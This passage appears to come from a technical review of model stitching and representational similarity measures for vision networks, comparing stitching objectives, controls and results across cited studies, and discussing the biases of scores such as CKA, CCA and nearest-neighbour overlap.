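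One variant of task-loss matching uses the end model's output probabilities as the target instead of the correct label. Csiszárik and colleagues found that the two versions gave closely correlated results, but Athanasiadis and colleagues found cases where they differ.

Athanasiadis and colleagues call task-loss matching too forgiving, because E may exploit quirks of the end model to get the labels right. They call direct matching too strict, because it penalises errors in directions that the later layers ignore. As a compromise, they train E to reproduce the end model's features at the cut and at every later layer up to the one before the output. The loss is the average over these layers of

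‖stitched features − original features‖ / ‖original features‖.

An error at the cut then matters more if it spreads through the later layers.

### Controls

The simplest control is to join the networks without training a map. When Lenc and Vedaldi set the map E to the identity between AlexNet and slightly different versions of it, the error exceeded 99 per cent on ImageNet's 1,000 categories, where guessing gives 99.9. Csiszárik and colleagues joined pairs of networks that differed only in their random initialization and the order of their training images. Without a map, the average loss on ten categories was 6.99 for a ten-layer network and 4.69 for a ResNet-20. Giving every category the same probability would give a loss of only ln 10 ≈ 2.30, so the joined networks were assigning high probability to wrong categories. The original networks' features may still have contained the same information,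 because a different order of the channels is enough to make direct joining fail.

Another control is to stitch a network to itself, starting from a random map E. The ideal E is then the identity, so any loss of accuracy comes from a failure to train E well. Lenc and Vedaldi found a modest loss in an AlexNet variant.

To check that E isn't doing the recognition itself, Bansal and colleagues used an untrained network as the front model. The penalty was high at deep layers but low at early ones. Successful stitching at the first few layers is weak evidence that two networks have learned the same features, because random filters work there too.

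The end model must stay frozen for the same reason. When Bansal and colleagues retrained all the later layers of a ResNet-164, the test could fail to distinguish a trained front model from an untrained one.

### First results on convolutional networks

Lenc and Vedaldi used task-loss matching and measured all errors on ImageNet. Some of their front models were trained on Places, a dataset of photographs labelled by scene type.

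| Front model | End model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet variant trained on ImageNet | AlexNet | nearly equivalent up to layer 4 |
| AlexNet trained on ImageNet and Places | AlexNet | slightly worse |
| AlexNet trained on Places only | AlexNet | layers 1 and 2 interchangeable, layer 5 poor |
| VGG16 | AlexNet | last pooling layer lowers the error from 42.5% to 34.9% |
| AlexNet | VGG16 | partial success, almost always with a clear loss |
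| ResNet-50 | VGG16 | mostly fails, except between the last convolutional stages |
| VGG16 | ResNet-50 | error above 90% at every layer |

The Places results suggest that early layers are general and later layers are task-specific. Bansal and colleagues' untrained control weakens the evidence that early layers are general, but not the evidence that later layers are task-specific, because the differences at layer 5 appeared in the same test where a network trained on ImageNet did better.

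VGG16 on its own has an error of 28.5 per cent, so putting its features into AlexNet closes a little over half the error gap between the two networks. AlexNet's later layers can therefore use better features than those they were trained with. VGG16's earlier layers worked much worse in AlexNet.

Lenc and Vedaldi suggest that stitching fails in the other direction because VGG16 has no residual connections, which makes its features incompatible with ResNet-50. But a failure to train E would look the same, and they describe the self-stitching control only for the AlexNet variant. Csiszárik and colleagues point out that a stitched network's performance is only a lower bound, because training may miss a better map. Lenc and Vedaldi also list among their findings that ResNet-50's layers cover VGG16's well, but their detailed results support this only for the last stages.

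Lenc and Vedaldi also stitched different layers of the AlexNet variant together. Replacing a later layer's features with an earlier layer's skips the layers between them, which could raise the error a lot, especially when layer 2 was skipped. Replacing an earlier layer's features with a later layer's runs some layers twice, which mostly preserved accuracy. They conclude that deep layers cover earlier ones but not the reverse.

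This is consistent with the earlier point that a layer covers the layers computed from it, because that point holds only if the allowed maps include the computations in between, and a linear E cannot perform the nonlinear steps of the skipped layers. When E maps later features to earlier ones, task-loss matching only requires it to produce an input that the remaining layers turn into the right label, even if that input doesn't match the early features. When Lenc and Vedaldi fed later features back in as pixels, the error stayed above 94 per cent. Their results therefore show that later features can replace earlier ones for classification, but don't show that the two contain the same information.

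### The effect of grid size

Layers with grids of the same size were usually easier to stitch, and Lenc and Vedaldi found that grid size predicted compatibility better than depth did. This complicates the comparison, because resizing can itself damage the representation. Enlarging a grid discards nothing, but going from VGG16's 56 × 56 grid to AlexNet's 13 × 13 grid by copying the nearest value discards about 94 per cent of the positions, and the aliasing described earlier can distort what remains.

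Grid size may therefore partly explain why the two directions differ within a single network. Grids shrink with depth, so replacing a late layer with an early one often requires shrinking the early layer's grid, while the opposite replacement requires enlarging the late layer's grid or no resizing. Skipping layers did less harm among AlexNet's third, fourth and fifth layers, which all have 13 × 13 positions.

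Resizing can't fully explain the errors, because the same reduction by a factor of about two gave errors from 59.2 to 95.4 per cent, depending on the layers. Features from layer 4 also matched layer 5 better than features from the second pooling layer did, although neither set needed resizing. A more direct control would resize the end model's own features by the same amount and measure the loss in accuracy.

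### Networks that differ in training

Bansal and colleagues avoided most problems with resizing by stitching networks of the same type at corresponding layers. They trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starts, including ResNets of several widths and depths and a small convolutional network. They also tested two vision transformers trained on synthetic images in the same ten categories. Every pair could be stitched at every layer with a penalty of at most about 3 percentage points. Networks trained on separate sets of images gave similar results. Bansal and colleagues conjecture that nearly all pairs of networks that ordinary training produces from the same kind of data can be stitched with a small penalty, a property they call stitching connectivity.

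The training objective mattered little for ResNet-50s on ImageNet. Front models trained without labels by SimCLR, SwAV or DINO could be stitched to a supervised network with a penalty of at most about 5 points. In a similar test on CIFAR-10, the penalty for SimCLR was at most 3 points, although CKA between the two networks ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers. Some differences lower CKA but don't affect stitching. For example, appending 1,000 random numbers to a layer's features lowers CKA, but E can give those numbers zero weight.

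Poorer labels mainly affected the later layers. Some front models were trained only to separate animals from objects, and others were trained on labels of which 10 or 50 per cent were random. The first half of their layers worked as well in a normal network as that network's own layers. This was no longer true when all the labels were random. The other front models must therefore have learned something useful that their labels did not specify, at least in the layers where an untrained front model fails.

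More training data, more training time and greater width all produced front layers that improved a weaker end model. Bansal and colleagues trained front models on 5,000, 10,000 and 25,000 images and stitched each to an end model trained on 10,000. The front model trained on 25,000 images lowered the error. This gain is unlikely to come from training E, because that would have helped the front model trained on 10,000 images just as much. The amount of data made the most difference in the middle layers. Bansal and colleagues then trained about half the layers of a ResNet-18, those at the beginning and end, on only 5,000 images. They froze these layers and trained the rest on the full dataset, and the resulting network was within 2 or 3 points of normal accuracy.

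### How the objective and starting point affect the result

Csiszárik and colleagues compared the two objectives on networks with the same architecture but different random initializations. Task-loss matching was almost perfect on ResNet-20, except at the first convolutional layer, where the stitched network kept only 80 per cent of the end model's accuracy. Direct matching did worse and failed completely at several layers, but it worked well at many others. In later layers, an orthogonal map did as well as a general linear one.

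They got the most reliable results by combining the objectives, starting task-loss matching from the least-squares solution. In a test with 50 random and 50 least-squares starts, most random starts led to similar accuracy, but some got stuck at poor solutions. Lenc and Vedaldi had found the starting point unimportant, but they compared only random matrices, random permutations and the identity.

When training on labels began from the least-squares solution, accuracy rose while the fit to the end model's features got worse. Part of the reason is that the size of a feature error doesn't indicate how much it matters, as in the AlexNet experiments with vertical flips. Giving more weight to large activations improved direct matching in the ten-layer network. Task-loss matching also did better than direct matching when E could pass on only 4, 8 or 16 combinations of channels. It still worked when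 80 to 90 per cent of E's coefficients were zero, while the accuracy of direct matching dropped sharply.

Task-loss matching does not find a unique map. Csiszárik and colleagues stitched a network to itself, initialized E as the identity, and trained it to lower the CKA between its output and the original features without losing accuracy. CKA fell below 0.7, while accuracy hardly changed. High accuracy therefore does not show that E reproduces the original features. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) discusses cases where stitching accuracy is a misleading measure of similarity.

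Relative accuracy can also make a result look better than it is. Csiszárik and colleagues stitched an ImageNet network to one trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. Depending on the layer, the stitched network kept 97.0 to 99.8 per cent of the end model's accuracy. But always giving the more common answer for each attribute would achieve 87.6 per cent of that accuracy. At the worst layer, the stitched network therefore kept only about three quarters of the end model's improvement over this baseline.

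### Stitching current vision models

These experiments used fairly small networks, and most pairs had learned from the same data. In *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stitched together large transformers that had been pretrained on different data with different objectives. Their main pair was the self-supervised DINOv2 and the vision-language model SigLIP 2, each with 24 layers. E was usually a small two-layer neural network instead of a linear map, and it was applied to each patch vector separately. The task was to classify satellite images. With a linear classifier on top, the unstitched DINOv2 scored 46.7 per cent and the unstitched SigLIP 2 scored 53.5 per cent.

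Both standard objectives had problems at early layers. Direct matching made the features at the cut almost identical to the end model's, but the frozen layers after the cut could amplify the small remaining differences. Task-loss matching had to adjust E through as many as 22 frozen layers, which Mai and colleagues believe makes training difficult. They therefore first trained E to reproduce the end model's final features, then continued training it with the labels.

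| Training of E | DINOv2 in front, cut at layer 2 | Layer 14 | Layer 22 | SigLIP 2 in front, cut at layer 2 | Layer 14 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 25.1% | 62.3% | 68.6% | 38.7% | 64.4% | 70.1% |
| Features at the cut, then labels | 33.1% | 67.3% | 70.3% | 35.8% | 69.4% | 72.1% |
| Final features, then labels | 51.7% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 53.8% | 69.6% | 72.2% |

The scores at layer 2 are low because training failed to find a suitable map, although one exists. With DINOv2 as the first network, direct matching alone gave 49.4 per cent, and further training on the labels lowered this to 33.1 per cent.

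A stitched network can beat both original models simply because E has adapted to satellite images. To control for this, Mai and colleagues stitched each model to itself with the same kind of map and the same training.

| Front model and end model | Cut at layer 6 | Layer 14 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 and DINOv2 | 41.5% | 59.7% | 69.9% |
| SigLIP 2 and SigLIP 2 | 50.5% | 62.0% | 68.9% |
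| DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 | 59.8% | 68.0% | 71.8% |
| SigLIP 2 and DINOv2 | 53.8% | 69.6% | 72.2% |

The mixed networks beat both self-stitched ones in 20 of 22 comparisons across three classification datasets and one segmentation dataset. Mai and colleagues conclude that stitching combines complementary strengths of the two models. The results at layers 14 and 22 support this better than those at layer 6, where both self-stitched models did worse than the untouched originals. An E close to the identity would have avoided that loss, so the control at layer 6 partly reflects poor training.

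The conclusion about equivalence also depends on the choice of E. With DINOv2 in front, a linear map reached only 26.1 per cent at layer 2, but 66.5 at layer 14 and 69.6 at layer 22. From layer 6 onwards, it stayed within four points of the nonlinear map in either direction. The two models are therefore close to interchangeable under linear maps for this task, except in their earliest layers. At layer 22, however, the linear map with DINOv2 in front gave no clear advantage over self-stitching.

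Mai and colleagues also trained E without labels on 1.1 million general images, then added a linear classifier for satellite images. With the cut at layer 22, the stitched network scored 53.8 per cent with SigLIP 2 as the end model and 50.0 per cent with DINOv2, no worse than the original end models. This is better evidence of a general correspondence between the two models, because E was not trained on the satellite task. But only the last two layers came from the end model, so the test provides little evidence about the middle of the networks.

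CLIP, a weaker model in these tests, did badly as the front model but well as the end model, as did AlexNet when paired with VGG16. If the front model discards information that the task needs, no end model can restore it.

*Relative* representations avoid training E. They describe each image by its similarities or distances to a fixed set of reference images, which makes descriptions from different models directly comparable. *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations* (2025) trains a classifier on one vision model's descriptions and applies it to another's, with good average accuracy. This tests whether two models can share a new classifier, which is easier than making one model's features work in another's existing layers.

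### Choosing where to stitch

Stitching is also becoming a way to build networks. Some language models take in images through two vision encoders, which doubles the computing resources needed for this step. Mai and colleagues let the encoders share their first 14 layers and got 84 per cent of the benefit of a second encoder with about 39 per cent of the resources it would need.

With two networks of 24 blocks each, there can be hundreds of places to join them, so developers need a way to choose without trying them all. Sanyal, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *KLAS*, train a linear probe after every block to predict the image's category. They then compare the probes' output probabilities p and q using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

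D(p‖q) = the sum over all categories y of p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)).

It is zero if the probes give the same probabilities. To score a connection from block i of the front model to the block after j in the end model, they compute

score(i, j) = D(pᵢ‖qⱼ) / D(qⱼ‖qⱼ₊₁),

with both divergences averaged over many images. A low score means that the two probes nearly agree, or that the end model's next block changes its predictions a lot and might therefore absorb a mismatch.

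Sanyal and colleagues tested this on two Swin transformers of different sizes, for which they already had a set of connections that worked well. Using their measure, they recovered 88.9 per cent of that set, compared with 61.1 per cent using a simple rule based on position, 33.3 per cent using direct matching and 5.5 per cent using CKA. The comparison with CKA is uneven because the probes learn from labels and CKA doesn't. Across several families of models, the networks they built were up to 1.21 points more accurate on ImageNet than those built with the positional rule, for the same amount of computation.

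They reached these accuracies only after fine-tuning for 50 epochs (passes through the training images). As with the untrained ResNet-164, further training of the later layers can hide a poor match, so high accuracy after fine-tuning is not evidence that the original representations were equivalent.

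## What a working stitched network does and does not show

Suppose that both networks stay frozen, E is one small matrix, and the stitched network still classifies new images as well as the end model does. It's tempting to conclude that the two representations carry the same information. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, reason this way when they say that representations with similar uses must in some sense encode similar information. Written out, the argument has three premises:

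1. E is too simple to recognise anything by itself, so whatever determines the label must already be in φ(x).
2. The frozen later layers give the right labels only if they receive features like those they were trained on, so Eφ(x) must be close to φ′(x).
3. If a simple map predicts φ′(x) from φ(x) on the test images, then φ carries the information in φ′.

The conclusion is that φ covers φ′, and success in both directions would make them equivalent. The first premise is roughly true, but the other two can be false.

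### Networks that use different cues

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested the argument by controlling the cues in the training images. They placed handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds and trained ResNet-18s on four versions of the data. In the first, each digit had its own colour, so either cue was enough to predict the label. In the second and third, they paired digits and colours at random, labelling the images by digit in one and by colour in the other. The fourth contained only plain coloured squares.

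They then stitched each network to the one that had learned digit shapes, training E with task-loss matching on images where digit and colour always agreed. These are the results for the earliest cut:

| Network trained on | Accuracy alone | As front model for the shape network | As end model for the shape network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either cue | 99.9% | 99.9% | 98.1% |
| Digit shape | 97.8% | 99.5% | 99.6% |
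| Colour, with random digits | 100.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Colour, without digits | 68.6% | 99.9% | 98.5% |

The stitched network was more accurate than the shape network alone at all five cuts, with either colour network in front. The results in the table are not surprising, because only one convolution and one pooling step come before the earliest cut, so the colour networks' features there probably still contain most of the digit's outline.

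To rule out such leaks, Smith and colleagues trained and tested E on coloured squares alone, with a network trained on greyscale digits as the end model. The stitched network was 100 per cent accurate at every cut, although its input contained no digit. This shows that E can make a digit network's later layers output "0" for a red square. The experiment differs from the usual stitching test because the end model had learned a different task.

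The table is also evidence against the idea that a gain in accuracy means better features. The network trained on plain squares and the shape network each improve the other's accuracy, so each would need to have better features than the other. Stitching the shape network to itself also raises its accuracy, from 97.8 to 99.5 per cent. E was trained on images in which colour gave the answer, so it could presumably use colour information that the shape network normally does not use.

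### Noise, birdsong and shifted labels

Smith and colleagues also replaced the front model with random feature vectors. They drew one vector per category, made thousands of slightly noisy copies of each, and trained E to connect the copies to an end model, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They also stitched other ResNet-50s that had learned different tasks. One of these was trained on Stylized ImageNet, which changes the texture of photographs so that a network has to rely on shape.

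| Front model and end model | Cut before block 1 | Block 3 | Block 5 | Final classifier | Comparison accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered noise and ImageNet | 4.8% | 96.6% | 100% | 100% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet and birdsong | 15.4% | 25.0% | 75.6% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| ImageNet and Stylized ImageNet | 58.4% | 61.5% | 70.4% | 74.3% | 60.2% |
| Stylized ImageNet and ImageNet | 10.6% | 17.6% | 45.5% | 49.2% | 76.1% |

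The comparison accuracy is the end model's own accuracy on its usual task, except in the third row, where it is measured on ordinary ImageNet photographs. For birdsong, the end model had learned to recognise ten species from pictures of their sounds, and E learned to assign ten ImageNet categories to those ten outputs.

Stitching just before the final classifier provides almost no evidence about the end model. Only one linear layer W remains after the cut, so the stitched network computes WEφ(x). If the rows of W are linearly independent, a suitable E can turn WE into any linear classifier, so stitching there is the same as linear probing of the front model. The birdsong network beats its comparison accuracy only at this cut, which makes that result much weaker evidence than it seems. The result for noise is stronger because several blocks of the ImageNet network still follow the cut.

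Smith and colleagues also stitched a digit network to itself with every label shifted by one, so that E had to make the network classify a 7 as an 8. This worked well at the later cuts, which supports the earlier finding by Csiszárik and colleagues that E can give high accuracy without reproducing the end model's usual features. The experiment doesn't show that different information can pass the test, because the front and end models carry the same information by construction.

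### Why a simple map is enough

Trained classifiers tend to gather the images of each category into a cluster. Suppose the front model's features for ten categories lie close to ten points m₁, …, m₁₀. Choose any ten feature vectors t₁, …, t₁₀ that the end model assigns to the right categories. If the ten points are affinely independent, which requires at least nine dimensions, then some matrix and added constant satisfy

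E mᵢ = tᵢ for every category i.

Suppose there are two categories and a single front feature, with m₁ = 0 and m₂ = 1, and the end model recognises the categories by the vectors (5, 0) and (0, 5). The map E(z) = (5 − 5z, 5z) sends 0 to (5, 0) and 1 to (0, 5), so the end model labels both categories correctly, whether the front feature came from colour, shape or a random number generator.

E only has to pass on the category, which takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits for ten equally common categories. It can discard everything else, including all differences between two dogs. The vectors tᵢ only need to be on the right side of the end model's decision boundaries, and the end model may never compute such features from an image.

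Smith and colleagues tested this explanation by making the noise clusters wider. As the radius grew from 0.5 to 1.0, the accuracy of a stitched digit network fell from 99.7 to 96.0 per cent, as expected if accuracy depends on how well the clusters are separated. The construction is harder with a 1×1 convolution, which must apply the same matrix at every grid position. This may be one reason noise failed at the earliest cuts of the ImageNet network, and the short training of E may be another.

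The premise about E's simplicity still holds, and E didn't create the label information. But on easy data almost any front model has that information, so a working stitch rules out few of them. A linear probe on an untrained ResNet-18 identified the coloured squares perfectly and got 82.9 to 98.3 per cent of greyscale digits right, depending on the layer. Bansal and colleagues' control with an untrained front model is therefore useful only when the task is too hard for random features.

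High accuracy does show that φ contains information about the label that is usable by predictors consisting of E followed by the end model's later layers. That is enough for building networks out of parts of existing ones. For example, Lin, Herbst and Jegelka (2026), in *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs*, use the weights of two networks to predict where to connect them, and judge the choice by how well the connection works.

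### Features the end model never produces

Hernandez and colleagues had already found signs that E might not reproduce the end model's features. They trained 16 small ResNets with 10 to 18 layers on CIFAR-10 and stitched all 256 ordered pairs, connecting every residual block of one network to every block of the other. A front layer worked at almost every earlier position in the end model, with depth measured as a share of each network's length. They had expected each layer to match only one or two layers at a similar depth.

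They offered two explanations. Late layers may retain more information than people assume, or at least everything needed for the label. Alternatively, E may "hack" the end model with unrealistic features that happen to trigger the right answer. To test the second explanation, they measured the distance between E's output and the end model's own features after task-loss matching and after direct matching. The distance was usually larger after task-loss matching, but the difference was smaller and less consistent than they had predicted, so they drew no firm conclusion.

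Balogh and Jelasity tested this more directly in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*. They trained ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10. For every layer, they trained a detector to distinguish the end model's normal features from unusual ones. They scored each detector by the probability that it rates a random stitched feature vector as more unusual than a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

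After task-loss matching, many scores were close to 1, even where the stitched network was highly accurate. This sometimes happened even when a layer was stitched to itself and E started from the least-squares solution, which in that case is the identity. After direct matching, high accuracy went together with normal features. These results contradict the premise that the later layers need familiar input. An unusual feature vector is not a faithful copy of φ′(x), but it isn't necessarily a trick either, because a detector may respond to differences that the later layers ignore.

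Balogh and Jelasity also checked whether each measure gives the highest similarity when a layer is compared with itself, and when it is compared with the corresponding layer of a separately trained network. Random guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time for the eight ResNet blocks and 8.3 per cent for the twelve transformer blocks.

| Measure | Same network, ResNet | Same network, transformer | Separate networks, ResNet | Separate networks, transformer |
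|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after task-loss matching | 63.8% | 24.2% | 35.3% | 10.0% |
| Accuracy after direct matching | 100% | 100% | 66.4% | 11.9% |
| Feature error after direct matching | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 25.2% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.1% | 34.8% |

Task-loss matching often fails to pick a layer as its own best match. This happens when accuracy has reached its ceiling. Many layers then give almost the same accuracy and small fluctuations decide which ranks first, so these failures don't mean that other layers are much more similar. For separately trained transformers, both stitching accuracies are close to chance.

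### Direct matching is too strict and not strict enough

Balogh and Jelasity recommend direct matching, followed by a test of the stitched network's accuracy. They support this with two further tests based on how accurately a linear probe can read the category. In the first, they removed more and more directions from a layer's features and checked whether the similarity score fell along with the probe's accuracy. The rank correlation was 0.86 to 0.92 for direct matching and 0.63 to 0.90 for CKA. In the second, they compared layers across networks, and the rank correlation was 0.89 to 0.98 for direct matching and 0.86 to 0.99 for CKA.

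These tests can't detect the problem Smith and colleagues raised. When colour and shape always indicate the same category, a probe can read that category almost perfectly from either network, so a measure would not score lower for treating the two networks as equivalent.

Direct matching has a similar problem in late layers. Suppose 95 per cent of the variance in the end model's features lies between categories. If the front model encodes only the category, E can still explain 95 per cent of the variance, whichever cue the front model used to identify the category. As in the example of the cows that always stood on grass, the fit would break down on images where the cues disagree, so the third premise can fail too.

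In other cases, direct matching is too strict because it penalises differences that don't affect the later layers' output. A linear E has limited freedom, so fitting these differences can also make it less accurate on features that do affect the output.

Athanasiadis and colleagues designed their objective to reduce this problem by also comparing the later layers. With four equally weighted layers, a relative error of 10 per cent that disappears after the cut adds 0.025 to the loss, while an error that stays at 10 per cent in all four layers adds 0.1.

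### Training on images that the front model cannot tell apart

Athanasiadis and colleagues argue that better objectives alone won't solve the problem, because none of them account for what the front model has discarded. They illustrate this with two functions, f and g, and a map that predicts g from f. The map fits the available inputs perfectly, but the fit breaks down when they include other inputs to which f gives the same values as the available ones.

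The functions f(x) = |x| and g(x) = x behave this way. For x = 1, 2 and 3, f predicts g exactly. But f also gives 1, 2 and 3 for the inputs −1, −2 and −3. A map from f(x) to g(x) trained on the negative inputs learns to predict −f(x), which has the wrong sign for every positive input. A map trained on both sets can do no better than predicting zero every time.

To apply the same idea to networks, they use the search from noise described earlier to find, for each training image x, an image x′ with φ(x′) ≈ φ(x). They give x′ to both networks and train E to turn the front model's features into the end model's response to x′. Then they test the stitched network on ordinary images.

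If the end model also treats x′ like x, the training targets hardly change and E still works. If the front model represents x′ as a dog but the end model responds to it as noise, E learns to turn dog features into the end model's response to noise, and then fails on real photographs of dogs. The targets must be the end model's responses because x and x′ have the same correct label, so training on labels would not reveal the difference.

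To score the result, they compare the category probabilities p of the end model with the probabilities q of the stitched network:

agreement = p·q / max(p·p, q·q).

For example, if p = (0.9, 0.1) and q = (0.6, 0.4), the agreement is 0.58/0.82 ≈ 0.71, although both networks choose the first category.

### Shortcuts and robust networks

Athanasiadis and colleagues tested the method on a shortcut. They added a pixel to CIFAR-10 images, using a different colour for each category. A ResNet-18 trained on these images relied on the pixel so heavily that it did barely better than chance on images without it. They used this ResNet-18 as the front model for a network trained on ordinary CIFAR-10, and trained E on images with the pixel.

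With standard stitching, agreement in deep layers was high for every objective, including direct matching, but with the new training images it quickly fell to chance. Among the other front models, agreement fell least for the end model itself, more for a copy trained from a different random start, and still more for a network that had learned its features without labels. The new images made little difference when the targets were the correct labels, which suggests that the images still contained the category as the front model represents it.

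In a second experiment, only E's training images contained the pixel shortcut, so neither network had seen it before. The front model had learned ten ImageNet categories. The researchers measured how much the agreement dropped when they reassigned the pixels to the wrong categories. With standard stitching, E came to rely on the pixel under every objective. With the new training images, the drop was much smaller and often close to zero. It remained larger in small vision transformers when E was trained to match the end model's output probabilities.

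The method also led to a different conclusion about robust networks, which are trained on images with small adversarial changes designed to cause mistakes. In 2023, Balogh and Jelasity used task-loss matching and found that robust and ordinary networks were functionally similar. Athanasiadis and colleagues also found high agreement on unaltered images with standard stitching, but found clear differences with the new method. Pairs of robust networks agreed most. This fits the findings by Nanda, Feather and their colleagues that ordinary networks have idiosyncratic invariances and that adversarial training reduces them.

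### What the method assumes

Attributing a drop in score on the new images to invariances the networks don't share assumes that training E on ordinary images finds the one best map. Athanasiadis and colleagues checked this assumption by stitching networks to themselves. On CIFAR-10, direct matching gave almost perfect agreement. But on a 100-category subset of ImageNet, matching the output probabilities of a larger vision transformer failed even for two identical copies, so a low score in that setting could reflect poor training rather than unshared invariances.

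As described earlier, the search for matching images finds only approximate matches that tend to stay close to noise, so it mainly tests how the end model responds to unnatural images. Two networks could use the same cues in every photograph and still get a low score because they treat noise differently. This may partly explain the lower agreement between copies that differ only in their random start.

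The method is therefore stricter than most applications need. It suits testing whether two networks ignore the same things, but a developer who only wants to classify photographs may not care what happens to images that no camera would produce. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent standard of functional similarity to check their scores against.

### Swapping part of the activity

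Stitching replaces all of the end model's features at the cut. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, replaces only the part that two networks appear to share. He rotates the activity vectors h₁ and h₂ of the networks with learned matrices Q₁ and Q₂, copies selected coordinates from the first to the second, and rotates the result back:

new h₂ = Q₂⁻¹[(I − D)Q₂h₂ + DQ₁h₁].

The matrix D selects the coordinates to copy. Suppose two networks count objects, and after rotation their vectors are (7, 0.2) and (3, −1), with the count in the first coordinate. Copying that coordinate from the first vector into the second changes the second to (7, −1). If the second network then gives seven responses instead of three, the coordinate controls its behaviour in the same way as in the first network.

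Grant trains the matrices on swaps in both directions and on swaps between two inputs of the same network, and reports the result for the direction that works worst. The swaps within a network make the method more likely to select activity that the network uses. Stitching has no such constraint, so a stitching map can draw on information in the front model that has no effect on that model's own behaviour, such as digit shapes that remain in a network trained to name colours.

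He compared the two methods on small recurrent networks that receive up to 20 items and must then produce the same number of responses. Stitching worked almost perfectly with a map of rank 2, which can pass on only two combinations of the features, but swapping needed four dimensions. A stitching map needs to produce only one adequate feature vector for each outcome, whereas a swap has to work alongside the rest of the second network's activity.

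Swaps between the recurrent networks and small transformers mostly failed, even though CKA rated their hidden activity as fairly similar. The failure makes sense because these transformers recount the items at every step, so changing the count at one step doesn't carry over to the next.

Grant tested the method only on networks that process sequences, including a small language model, and it doesn't guarantee that the copied part is free of irrelevant activity. The method also might not distinguish between Smith and colleagues' colour and shape networks. In late layers, each network presumably has features that determine its answer. Copying those features from the colour network to the shape network would probably make the shape network give the colour network's answer. The swap would then count as a success even though the two networks used different cues.

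## Similarity scores and the dispute over convergence

Stitching and swapping require training a new map for every pair of layers. A similarity score needs only the two tables of features, so researchers can compute it for every pair of layers in hundreds of models. But the score reduces all the ways two representations can differ to one number, and different scores can lead to opposite conclusions about the same networks. The choice of score matters most for the claim that neural networks converge on a common representation as they improve, because the evidence for it is strong under some scores and weak under others.

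### What changes each score

CCA, the Procrustes distance and CKA all depend on how far apart the features place the images or on how the features vary together. Nearest-neighbour overlap uses only the identity of the closest images. Let N(i) be the k images nearest to image i in the first representation and N′(i) the k nearest in the second. Then

overlap = average over all images i of |N(i) ∩ N′(i)| / k.

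If the two lists of ten have three images in common on average, the overlap is 0.3.

| Score | Unaffected by | Most affected by | Value for unrelated features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | any invertible linear map | directions of tiny variance, which count as much as large ones | rises with the number of features and reaches 1 when they match the number of images |
| Procrustes distance | rotation and uniform scaling | directions in proportion to their variance | falls towards 0 as features outnumber images |
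| CKA | rotation and uniform scaling | the few directions of largest variance, and outliers | rises towards 1 as features outnumber images |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | any change that leaves the lists of neighbours the same | near-ties and the size of the image set | k/(n − 1) for n images |

Suppose a layer has 100 independent features, one with variance 100 and the others with variance 1. Deleting the 99 small features removes about half of the total variance, along with any information those features carried about a label. CKA between the full layer and the remaining feature is still 0.995, because CKA weights each direction by the square of its variance. The squared Procrustes distance, which weights directions by the variance itself, is 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 2. CCA equals 1 because it averages over the representation with fewer features, and the one remaining feature also appears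 in the full layer.

As the rescaling of a ReLU feature showed, CKA can change while the network's output stays the same, a point Davari and others also made in 2022. A single outlier can have a much larger effect. If 1,000 images have ten features of equal variance, and one image moves very far from the rest without crossing the classifier's boundaries, CKA between the original and altered features falls from 1 to about 0.003, because that image now dominates the dot products. Conversely, if the same image is an extreme outlier in two unrelated representations, CKA between them is close to 1. Nearest-neighbour overlap would hardly change in either case, but it misses changes in layout that leave each image's neighbours the same, such as all the dogs moving away from all the cats.

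### Similarity between unrelated features

A score can be high even if two tables have nothing to do with each other. For CCA, this follows from the exact-fit theorem. For CKA, the reason is the diagonal of the two tables of dot products. Fill two feature tables with independent random numbers. The dot products between different images are positive as often as negative, so on average they contribute nothing to the numerator of CKA. Each image's dot product with itself is positive in both tables, and these n entries keep the numerator above zero. With n images and d features of equal variance, the result is

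CKA ≈ d/(n + d).

With 100 features and 10,000 images, this is 0.01. With 1,024 images, it is 0.5 for 1,024 features and 0.89 for 8,192.

Real features vary much more in some directions than in others, which lowers the chance level. The number that matters is then the participation ratio, which Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, describe as a measure of effective dimensionality:

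R = (sum of the variances)² / (sum of the squared variances).

The variances are measured along the principal directions of the features. The layer above, with one large and 99 small features, has R ≈ 3.9. R replaces d in the formula for chance CKA, so a layer with 4,096 features but R = 50 has a chance level of only about 0.05 on 1,024 images.

The problem is severe in comparisons between networks and brains, where a table often has many more features than rows. To address it, Murphy and others recommend a debiased version of CKA and two controls, one with random features and one with shuffled pairs, in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024). The debiased version leaves out the diagonals and adjusts the other terms so that the numerator is zero on average for unrelated features.

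Similarity scores are also more stable when they are computed on more images. Many comparisons use about a thousand, but *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that most versions of CKA stabilised at 10,000 ImageNet images, and that the version most sensitive to close neighbours needed 30,000.

### Testing the scores

To find out which score to trust, researchers need pairs of representations whose similarity they know by other means. Ding and colleagues checked whether a score tracks the difference in accuracy between two networks. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark by Klabunde and others, applies six tests to 24 scores and uses two kinds of ground truth. The first is how much two networks' predictions differ, which a good score should track. For the second, the researchers build groups of models that should be similar within a group and different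 across groups, and check whether a score separates them.

Both kinds of test are useful, but the first has the weakness that Smith and colleagues exposed in stitching, because a score does better on it by rating two networks as similar even if they rely on different cues. The second kind can include such a pair if the experimenter thinks of it.

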